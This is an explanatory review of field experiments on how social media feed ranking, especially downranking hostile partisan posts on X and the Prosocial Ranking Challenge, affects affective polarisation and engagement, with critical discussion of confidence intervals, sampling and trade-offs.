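The extension also placed small surveys in the feed that looked like posts but had a yellow background. Some asked "At the moment, how do you feel about" the other party, and participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100. Others asked how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt. On average, each participant answered the question about the other party about 13 times.

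The table compares each treatment group with its own control group. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AAPA posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
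| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

These estimates come from the 2024 version of the paper. They are consistent with the abstract in *Science*, where Piccardi and colleagues describe both shifts in warmth as more than two points.

The main results cover only people who completed the final survey and answered at least one survey in the feed. When the researchers included everyone who completed the final survey, the effects shrank slightly, to +1.87 degrees (0.05 to 3.69) and −2.24 (−4.40 to −0.08). In the downranking experiment, this may be because in-feed surveys appeared only when the feed contained an AAPA post. People who never answered an in-feed survey probably had fewer hostile posts to move down, so the extension changed their feeds less.

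Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own party before the experiment, but the final survey in the released data contains no such rating, so nobody can use these data to calculate whether the gap between their ratings of the two parties changed.

#### Anger and sadness

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, and those who saw more reported more of both. Calm and excitement did not change significantly in either experiment. The researchers found no significant effect on any of the four emotions the day after the experiment, and they conclude that the changes were probably short-lived.

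The two surveys asked different questions, however. The in-feed survey asked how angry people felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The final survey asked how often they had felt angry while reading social media in the past week, with five possible answers. If people were less angry every time they scrolled, the second answer should have fallen too. It did fall slightly in the downranking group, by 0.12 points (−0.26 to 0.02). A small but repeated effect might be hard to detect when people have to recall a whole week and choose from only five answers.

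The ratings in the feed partly measure how people react to a single hostile post they have just read, because of where the surveys appeared. In the downranking experiment, the extension placed each survey where it would directly follow an AAPA post, so the control group saw the hostile post just before the question and the treatment group did not. In the other experiment, the treatment group saw an inserted hostile post just before the question and the control group did not. A platform would therefore care more about the ratings from the day after.

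#### No detected difference between the parties

The researchers found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans. The 2024 version of the paper calls the effect "consistent and bipartisan", but the abstract in *Science* is more accurate in reporting "no detectable differences across party lines".

About two thirds of the participants were Democrats, which left roughly 200 Republicans in the main analysis of the downranking experiment. Judging by the width of the published confidence interval, the difference between the effects on the two parties would have had to be about four degrees, twice the average effect, to reach significance. Downranking could therefore have worked well for one party and hardly at all for the other without the researchers detecting it.

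#### The other seven attitudes

None of the other seven AAPA attitudes changed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Two changes were significant before the correction. People who saw fewer hostile posts became somewhat less biased in evaluating politicised facts, and people who saw more became more opposed to cooperation between the parties. With seven attitudes tested in two experiments, a couple of such results could be due to chance.

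This fits the earlier evidence. Jia and colleagues found no effect on support for undemocratic practices, and in the large survey experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, treatments that reduced animosity often left such support unchanged. Downranking posts that express antidemocratic attitudes has so far made readers a little warmer towards the other party, but no study has shown that it reduces their support for undemocratic practices.

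### How firm is the two-degree result?

Both confidence intervals for the day after the experiment nearly include zero, so either result could have been non-significant if a few answers had been different.

Piccardi and colleagues used a 70-person pilot to choose sample sizes that should have given them a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 and 2.5 degrees. The participants' answers were noisier than expected, and an experiment with intervals as wide as the published ones would detect a true effect of that size only a little more than half the time. When the chance of detection is this low, significant results tend to overstate the true effect, because only fairly large estimates reach significance. The real effect of downranking may therefore be somewhat below two degrees.

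The effect on warmth is much less likely to be zero. The two experiments used different participants, and the researchers filed their predictions in advance. If hostile posts had no effect on warmth, the chance of getting two results this strong, both in the predicted direction, would be about 3 in 10,000. The ratings in the feed show an effect in the same direction and are more clearly different from zero, although they come from the same people and partly reflect momentary reactions.

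#### Similar effects from very different doses

Cutting exposure by 91% and raising it by 23% had effects of about the same size, which is odd. Before the feeds changed, AAPA posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, and they saw an average of 158 posts a day, so they saw very roughly 17 AAPA posts a day. Downranking would have reduced that to one or two, while the other treatment would have raised it to about 21. Removing about 15 posts a day warmed participants' feelings toward the other party by 2.1 degrees, while adding about four cooled them by 2.5.

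The position of the surveys is a good explanation for the ratings in the feed. In both experiments, the treatment and control groups differed by one hostile post just before the question, regardless of what happened in the rest of the feed. This also explains why anger fell by 5.05 points in one experiment and rose by 5.13 in the other.

That explanation does not work for the next-day survey, where the inserted posts may have had a stronger effect than the ones that moved down. The extension drew the inserted posts from the highest-scoring posts in the feeds of people with the same political leaning, so they were probably harsher and more likely to attack the other party.

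The true effects may also have differed in size. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, downranking should have had about four times the effect of the other treatment. A warming of 2.4 degrees and a cooling of 0.6 would fit that pattern, and both numbers lie inside the published intervals. The data are too imprecise to separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by assigning several groups to different amounts of the same posts, for example by downranking a quarter, half or all of them.

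### Who took part

Of about 5,600 people who began the screening, 1,256 completed the experiment. Many dropped out at the start because they were on a phone or had an unsupported browser. Those who installed the browser extension then had to let it scroll through their feed and collect about 180 posts. The study excluded people if fewer than 5% of these posts were about politics or social issues, which ruled out about a quarter of those screened.

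The researchers asked participants to use X daily, sent them a reminder every evening, and paid them $20 for completing the study. A notice prompted anyone who opened the chronological feed to switch back to "For You".

None of this undermines the comparison between the randomly assigned groups, which also had similar dropout rates. But the result applies to partisans who see a fair amount of politics, use a computer and are willing to install research software. The extension would have moved few posts in a feed with little political content.

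Piccardi and colleagues defend the 5% filter by saying they wanted participants for whom the change could make a difference. That is reasonable for testing whether hostile posts have an effect, but the average effect across all X users would probably be smaller. For the *Science* version, they added an analysis that gives some participants more weight so that the sample matches X users in party, education and race. This can correct for having too many Democrats, but not for excluding people who use X only on their phones or rarely see political posts.

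### Did participants guess what was happening?

Participants sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. If people in the downranking group had realised that their feeds had become friendlier, they might have rated the other party more warmly to be helpful.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether the extension had affected their experience on X. About 74% said they had noticed nothing, and the share was similar in all four groups. Some of the others wrote that they had seen more politics, and they were also spread evenly across the groups. The researchers then trained a program to guess from these answers whether a participant had been in the treatment or the control group. It scored 47% in the downranking experiment and 51% in the other, which is close to chance.

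This is good evidence that participants did not know which group they were in. They must have realised that the study was about feelings towards the other party, since they answered the same question about a dozen times. But so must the control groups, so this cannot easily explain a difference between treatment and control. The repeated question could still have made everyone think harder about the other party than they normally would while scrolling.

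With the mock feed, participants could more easily connect the posts to the questions about the parties, because they read 60 political posts in a row and answered the questions in the same session. But they didn't know what the other groups saw, and the downranking group had no sign that its feed was in an unusual order. The warning labels were the only change participants could plainly see.

### What other researchers made of it

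Outside experts have mostly praised the method but questioned how widely the results apply. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello calls the work excellent but notes that the study was short, took place during a heated election campaign and was biased by requiring a browser extension. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online polarisation, says elections make people more emotionally sensitive, so the same change to the feed might have a smaller effect in quieter times. Neither disputes that the hostile posts caused the change in feelings.

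Piccardi and colleagues already concede most of these points in the 2024 version of their paper. They respond to the concern about the short period by arguing that a platform would apply the ranking continuously, so its effect would not depend on a single week of treatment. That is fair, but they assume people would keep responding to the change instead of getting used to it.

*Science* also published *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, a commentary by Allen and Tucker (2025) on why this experiment found an effect when the earlier ones on Facebook and Instagram had not. According to an online summary of the commentary, one possible reason is that the earlier experiments changed general features, such as the order of the whole feed, while the extension acted on individual posts based on their content. X had also loosened its moderation by 2024, so its users may have seen harsher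 posts than Facebook's users did in 2020.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that experiments that change individuals' feeds often find small effects or none, whereas studies of social media's spread through whole populations have linked it to more hate crimes, lower trust and greater polarisation. Such experiments can miss effects that appear only when a platform changes everyone's feed. The effect of downranking these posts for everyone could therefore be larger than two degrees, or smaller if writers learned to evade the classifier.

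The experiment on X also did not compare downranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Its control groups kept X's own ranking, so the results show an improvement only over that ranking.

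## Do other changes to ranking reduce polarisation?

Besides moving hostile posts down, a platform could promote friendly posts, add news, show fewer posts from like-minded accounts, or sort everything by date. Researchers have tested all of these changes on real users. In a large experiment in 2024, new rankers slightly reduced affective polarisation, but experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023 found no effect on it.

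### Five rankers on three platforms

The 2024 experiment was the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit designs for a better feed, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. Like Piccardi's team, they used a browser extension. Their extension could add and delete posts as well as reorder them, and it worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time.

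More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,100 installed the extension, and 9,386 answered the first full survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Each ranker had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and a control group about twice that size kept the platforms' own ranking. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers surveyed 5,700 people in the week before the presidential election and 3,739 in mid-January. Two rankers started on 6 September and the other three in October, so the results on attitudes reflect at most about four and a half months of altered feeds, and often only a few weeks.

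#### What each ranker did

"Uprank Bridging" sorted posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores: reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity (a sense of shared interests or outlook). The researchers had also planned to include nuance, but dropped it because that classifier mostly responded to comment length.

"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" started from the same average and subtracted two penalties:

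score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers manipulative or divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. The toxicity penalty covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A post calling the other party's voters traitors might get 0.1 for bridging, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity (invented numbers), for a score of 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.6. Both rankers only reordered posts, moving them by about 30% of a batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

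"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict common ideas about each party. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected the replacements from several hundred accounts, pages and forums. The examples in its prompt include a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African Americans and the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The ranker also used posts that a user would probably disagree with from sources they usually agree with, and posts they would probably agree with from sources they usually disagree with.

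"Diverse Approval" replaced posts about politics or social issues with political posts that both sides would probably like. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, so one with scores of 5 and 2 failed. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates.

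"Add News" inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organisations consider reliable, without deleting any existing posts. The inserted posts made up at most 15% of what a person saw in a day. A quarter of them came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranker picked stories similar to posts that had recently appeared in the person's feed.

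#### A small fall in polarisation

The researchers measured polarisation with an index of four survey answers. Participants rated each party's voters on the feeling thermometer and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. A higher index means a larger gap between a person's feelings about the two sides.

The researchers estimated the effect with a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in the index in the treated groups with the change in the control group. For example, if the thermometer gap fell from 41 to 40 degrees with a new ranker and rose from 41 to 41.5 in the control group, the estimated effect would be −1.5 degrees. The table shows their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

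| Ranker | Change in polarisation index, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| **All five together** | **−0.027** | **−0.051 to −0.003** |

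The pooled result is the main one because the researchers committed to it in advance. Its p-value of about 0.02 is low enough to be significant in a single test, but polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for all ten.

The registered plan, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), also left the researchers some choice. It says they will standardise the four answers and add them up, but not that they will subtract one party's ratings from the other's. Adding warmth towards both parties would not measure polarisation, so the natural reading is that they would use the gap between the ratings. The plan allowed for up to 12,000 people in the last survey, more than three times as many as answered it.

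On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so the result is not quite significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues describe it as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found, but that was a change in warmth towards the other party, not in the gap. In the Challenge, about half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. If the same is true of the thermometer gap, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees.

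Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which was also statistically significant. But support for partisan violence and empathy with the other party did not change significantly. Neither did participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, even in the group that got extra news.

All five estimates point towards less polarisation, and Tom Stafford infers in *Another algorithm is possible* that the platforms' own rankers tend to polarise people. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same control group. If its members became slightly more polarised for unrelated reasons, every ranker would look beneficial. A ranker that adds good journalism could also reduce polarisation even if the platform's own feed had no effect on it.

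#### Did the downranking make the difference?

Comparing the two rankers based on Perspective seems to test downranking directly. The ranker that only promoted bridging posts had no significant effect, but the one that also penalised toxic and divisive posts did. Stray and colleagues suggest that moving some content down "may be an important aspect" of reducing polarisation.

The evidence for this is thin. The two estimates differ by 0.027 standard deviations, and given the sizes of the groups, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.02. A gap this large could easily arise by chance even if the two rankers worked equally well. One result was statistically significant and the other was not, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.027 would have required four or five times as many people in each group.

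The two rankers also overlap. A post can move up a batch only if others move down, and an insulting post will usually score poorly for respect and compassion, so Uprank Bridging must have downranked many hostile posts too. The experiment supports the conclusion that the combined ranker did better than the platforms' own ranking. It doesn't show how much the penalties contributed, or that promoting bridging posts has no effect without them. The result for Add News suggests that a feed may be able to reduce polarisation without targeting hostile posts.

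### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics worked with employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Because Meta took part, the researchers could change feeds on phones as well as computers. Meta funded the project but had no right to block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less incivility and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over issues or political knowledge.

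Guess also led an experiment that removed reshared posts from people's feeds (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Reshares can carry a post far beyond its author's followers, so critics often blame them for spreading inflammatory material. Removing them did not reduce polarisation either. It left people knowing less about politics, according to Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves*, 2023).

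The third experiment tested the popular theory that social media traps people in echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) studied 23,377 users for three months. For the treatment group, Facebook downranked everything from friends, pages and groups that probably shared the user's politics, including non-political posts. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% of what the control group saw.

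Most of the replacement posts came from sources that leaned neither way, whose share rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. The share from sources with opposing politics rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. None of the eight main political attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed measurably. Participants reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

Nyhan and colleagues caution that showing people fewer like-minded posts might do little good even if showing them more would do harm. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction.

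#### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook changed its ranking while these experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of election fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. This lower exposure began on 3 November and covered more than half of the experiments' three months.

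The problem is most serious for the experiment on chronological feeds, because the comparison group used Facebook's ranked feed. Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 78% as much as the chronological feed. The difference would have been 22% instead of 41%. This overstates the correction, since the measures covered only part of the period and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

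Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers stood by their overall conclusions, replying that their results were always relative to the ranking Facebook used at the time. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly, but the research team had not discussed them much.

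Bagchi and colleagues did not measure polarisation or hostile posts. They argue that the emergency measures could also have affected other results if exposure to misinformation goes together with exposure to partisan news. That is plausible, and it makes the null result for chronological feeds less informative about Facebook in ordinary times. If the measures applied equally to both groups in the experiment on like-minded sources, the comparison between them would still be fair, though it would describe a feed that the measures had already changed.

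### Turning X's ranking on and off

All the participants in Meta's experiment on chronological feeds started with a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of switching ranking on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because users could choose either feed in their settings.

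Switching the ranking on moved some political opinions to the right. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and 40.9% of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of the others. An index of all these opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect.

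The researchers think X's ranking introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Among people who had switched to the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher. Switching off the ranking would not remove these posts, because users would still follow the accounts. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, though adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the results.

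The ranking may therefore have had its effect before Meta's experiment began, which could explain why the experiment found no change in political opinions. But this doesn't explain the results on affective polarisation, which did not change significantly in either direction on X. For people who switched the ranking on, the estimated effect on a combined measure of polarisation and party loyalty was −0.004 standard deviations. Judging by its p-value, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.04 to 0.03.

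That result is surprising because the audit by Milli's team found more hostility between parties in Twitter's ranked feed only a few months earlier. The increase may have been too small to affect people's feelings over seven weeks, or other changes may have offset it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed contained more posts from activists but also more entertainment, at 51.6% of posts compared with 42.4%.

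### Why do the results differ?

The table compares these experiments with the downranking experiment on X.

| Experiment | Platform and year | Time before the last survey | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Up to 4.5 months | Five new rankers | Index down by 0.027 standard deviations |
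| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Up to 3 months | Chronological order | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Up to 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Ranking switched on or off | No significant change |

#### Sample size and measurement

The results conflict less than they appear to in the last column. The Challenge's estimate is tiny, and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The interval for switching on X's ranking includes effects of the same size. A true effect of 0.01 or 0.02 standard deviations would be compatible with both intervals.

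But a small sample cannot explain why showing people less content from like-minded sources on Facebook had no detectable effect. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so any effect was probably smaller than the Challenge's headline figure.

The studies also used different measures. Piccardi's team measured warmth towards the other party, and the Challenge measured the gap between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues combined polarisation with party loyalty, which rarely changes within weeks.

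Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* argues that stable attitudes generally don't respond to short-term changes in a product, so null results on measures of those attitudes are weak evidence about whether rankers matter. This is a good reason to be cautious about the null results, but it can't fully explain them, because thermometer ratings did change after only a week of downranking on X.

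#### Period and platform

Experiments during the 2020 campaign found no effect on polarisation, those during the 2024 campaign found small effects, and the one on X in 2023, outside a presidential election year, found none. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that election campaigns make attitudes harder to change because voters hear political messages from every side, or the idea that they make attitudes easier to change because emotions run high. Facebook's emergency measures are a more specific reason to treat 2020 as unusual, but the other experiments don't show how much difference those measures made.

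The choice of platform looks more important at first, because changing how political posts are ranked has less effect on a feed that contains few of them. Politics made up a median of 6.9% of what US Facebook users saw in 2020, compared with about a third of the posts in the feeds that Piccardi's team studied. The classifiers used different definitions of politics, and Piccardi's team had excluded people who saw very little of it, but the difference is still large.

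Other results show that the platform alone does not determine whether a change reduces polarisation. Switching X's own ranking on or off had no effect on polarisation. In an earlier Facebook experiment, Levy (2021) persuaded users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, which reduced polarisation by 0.96 degrees, according to Stray and colleagues.

The Challenge's own data are ambiguous. Among people who had not used X on their computers before the experiment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. But when the researchers also included people who used X for up to five minutes a week, it fell by 0.027, the same as in the full sample. Heavy use of X therefore can't have produced the result.

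#### Dose

The experiments changed people's exposure to hostile posts by very different amounts. Reducing like-minded sources on Facebook cut uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. Downranking on X removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day. The categories differ, since a post can be uncivil without attacking a party, but a change of one post a day is a weak test of whether hostile posts affect polarisation.

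In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, makes a broader version of this argument. He says Meta's experiments reduced a user's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, without changing what the user's friends and family saw. He concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, although other evidence makes a very large contribution unlikely.

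Low exposure to the reranked feeds probably also limited the Challenge's effect. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit. Their phones still showed the ordinary feeds. Piccardi's team, by contrast, had asked people to use X on a computer every day. Stray and colleagues have not yet reported how much toxic content their rankers kept people from seeing, so nobody can calculate the effect per hostile post avoided.

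In the parallel experiment on X, adding about four hostile posts a day had as large an effect as removing 15. This is evidence against the idea that the effect simply grows with the number of hostile posts added or removed, though both estimates were imprecise.

#### What the change targeted

Meta's experiments changed general features of the feed, as Allen and Tucker's commentary noted, and affected hostile posts only as a side effect. These side effects could also work against each other. For example, Facebook's chronological feed showed people less incivility but more politics. Piccardi and colleagues noted before their experiment that earlier attempts to show people more content from the other side had sometimes reduced polarisation and sometimes increased it. This is understandable, since a post from the other side can be a thoughtful argument or an insult. Piccardi and colleagues therefore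 targeted hostile content directly. Jonathan Stray's article about the Challenge, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, also gives the different algorithms as the most likely reason why the Challenge found an effect and Meta's experiments did not.

This explanation fits most of the evidence. The downranking experiment and the more successful of the two Perspective rankers both chose posts by what they said, while changes that ignored what posts said did not change polarisation. Add News is a partial exception because it chose posts by topic and the reliability of the outlet, but it also controlled the kind of content people saw.

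Diverse Approval's result is harder to explain. The ranker replaced most of the political posts in people's main feeds, which must have removed many hostile ones, with posts that had cross-party appeal. If hostile political posts were the main cause of animosity, it should have been among the best rankers, yet its estimated effect was the smallest of the five. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as that of Add News. The ranker also did not change comments and began a month later than the two Perspective rankers. Still, its weak result is a reason for caution about assuming that removing hostile posts from view is enough. Brady and colleagues' study is another, because their Bluesky feed showed people less toxicity than engagement ranking did, with no reported change in how they felt about the other party.

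## What does downranking cost in engagement and user experience?

Platforms earn most of their money by showing advertisements to people who keep scrolling, so they are unlikely to adopt a ranker that drives users away, even if it makes people friendlier to the other party. How much downranking reduces engagement depends on how heavily the platform penalises hostile posts, which posts replace them and how long the change lasts.

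### The trade-off as a formula

A platform that already predicts engagement can subtract a penalty for hostility:

score = E − λA

E is the post's predicted engagement and A is its AAPA score. The platform chooses λ (lambda), the amount of predicted engagement it will give up to avoid one AAPA point. If λ is 0, the formula ranks posts by predicted engagement alone. If λ is very large, the formula ranks them almost entirely by AAPA score, as Jia and colleagues did on their mock feed.

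Suppose a feed contains three posts, with these invented values:

| Post | Predicted engagement (E) | AAPA score (A) |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the other party's voters | 10 | 6 |
| A one-sided complaint about taxes | 8 | 2 |
| A photograph of a reopened bridge | 6 | 0 |

If λ is 0.6, the attack scores 10 − 3.6 = 6.4, the complaint 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 and the photograph 6, so the complaint moves to the top.

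To calculate the lost engagement, we also need to know how far people scroll. Suppose the user always sees the top post, has a 60% chance of reaching the second and a 30% chance of reaching the third. With ordinary engagement ranking, expected engagement is 10 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 16.6, and the user sees an average of 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2 AAPA points. The table shows what happens as λ rises.

| λ | Order | Expected engagement | AAPA points seen |
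|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Attack, taxes, bridge | 16.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.67 | Taxes, attack, bridge | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.67 to 1 | Taxes, bridge, attack | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| Above 1 | Bridge, taxes, attack | 13.8 | 3.0 |

Moving the attack down one place reduces engagement by 5% and avoids 22% of the hostility. With further reductions, the engagement lost per AAPA point avoided rises from 0.5 units to 0.67, and finally to 1, when the photograph moves above the mild complaint. A platform that can accept only a small loss of engagement should therefore start with a low λ, which makes the reductions that lose the least engagement per point.

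All four of these orders lie on the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, which means that no other order of the same posts would reduce hostility without also reducing engagement. The order "bridge, attack, taxes" lies inside the frontier. It has an expected engagement of 14.4 and 4.2 AAPA points, so switching to "taxes, bridge, attack" would increase engagement and reduce hostility. A platform whose feed is inside the frontier can reduce hostility without losing engagement. A feed could be inside the frontier if the platform's predictions are poor, or if the actions it counts are a bad guide to what keeps people on the platform.

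The example assumes that people scroll equally far regardless of what they have just read. But an insult at the top of the feed might draw someone into a long argument or make them close the page, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger. Researchers using browser extensions cannot see a platform's engagement predictions, so they have tested particular penalties instead of varying λ.

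### Time and likes on X

In the downranking experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues recorded how often participants opened the feed, how long they kept it on screen, and how many of the viewed posts they liked or reposted. The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper.

| | Control group | Hostile posts moved down | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 46.8 | 42.2 | 0.10 |
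| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| Posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 0.43 |
| Posts reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.50 |

The p-values for likes and reposts come from comparisons that adjust for people's activity before the feeds changed. None of the differences in likes, reposts, or the number of new posts and replies is statistically significant. In the abstract of that version, Piccardi and colleagues state that the interventions "do not significantly impact traditional engagement metrics".

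That is accurate, but downranking may still reduce engagement. A non-significant result means chance could plausibly explain the difference, and in a small or noisy experiment chance can explain large differences. The 4.6-minute difference is 10% of the time people spent on X, which would alarm any platform. Time on X also varied widely between participants, with an average of 43.8 minutes a day but a median of only 19.2, so a few heavy users can shift a group's average by several minutes.

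The experiment does not rule out a drop in engagement. Adjusted for earlier activity, the estimated effect on daily sessions was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.05), which is consistent with anything from a loss of about 8% of sessions to a gain of 3%. For the share of posts liked, the interval runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 0.4. Participants had liked 4.73% of posts before the feeds changed, so a 1-point fall would cut that share by about a fifth.

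The parallel experiment, which added hostile posts, suggests that downranking may not explain the whole 4.6-minute difference. If hostile posts keep people on X, adding them should have increased their time there. Instead, participants who saw more of them spent 41.3 minutes a day on X, compared with 44.4 in their control group (P = 0.12), and opened the feed slightly less often. Piccardi and colleagues write that the differences were consistently in the expected direction, but the differences in time and sessions were not.

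The conclusion seems to have changed in the *Science* version, whose abstract no longer mentions engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes, but it gives no figures. The number of likes could fall without any change in the share of posts liked, because people who see fewer posts have fewer chances to like one. The data that Piccardi and colleagues released include both measures.

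The experiment was also poorly suited to measuring whether people would leave, because the payment and daily reminders gave participants a reason to keep opening the calmer feed even if they lost interest in it.

### What takes the place of a hostile post

When a hostile post moves down, another post moves up, so the effect on engagement depends on how much engagement each one gets. Before their feeds changed, participants liked 4.6% of the posts they saw that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA), compared with 5.23% of other political posts and 4.29% of non-political ones. They reposted AAPA posts about as often as other political posts (0.662% and 0.674%).

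Replacing a hostile post with a milder political one should therefore bring slightly more likes, and replacing it with a non-political one slightly fewer. On X, the replacements were a mixture. AAPA posts made up 10.6% of the feed, other political posts about 21.4% and non-political posts about 68%. If the replacements had the same proportions as the rest of the feed, their average like rate would be

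(21.4 × 5.23% + 68 × 4.29%) ÷ 89.4 = 4.5%

This is almost the same as the 4.6% for AAPA posts. With roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day, the expected loss is about one like every two or three months. The calculation is rough because it combines averages across participants, but it suggests that a platform would lose very few likes by replacing hostile posts with others.

But likes may be the wrong measure, because hostile posts tend to draw replies, which X weighted much more heavily than likes in 2023. Piccardi and colleagues do not give separate reply rates for hostile and milder posts. A post can also hold someone's attention without a visible reaction, for example while they read an argument in the comments.

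### Time spent with five new rankers

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X, gives more precise results because it had many more participants and lasted longer. Stray and colleagues found that, across the five rankers combined, people spent less time on two of the platforms and more on the third. The percentages below are approximate and are based on the average time participants spent on each site.

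| Platform | Change in minutes per day | Approximate percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −7% |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −10% |
| X | +0.32 | +11% |

Total time spent across the three platforms fell by about 15 seconds a day, or 2%. The paper's subtitle, "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits the results for X better than those for Facebook or Reddit.

Four of the five rankers followed the same pattern, though not every result was statistically significant. The exception was Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably like. It reduced time spent on X but had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

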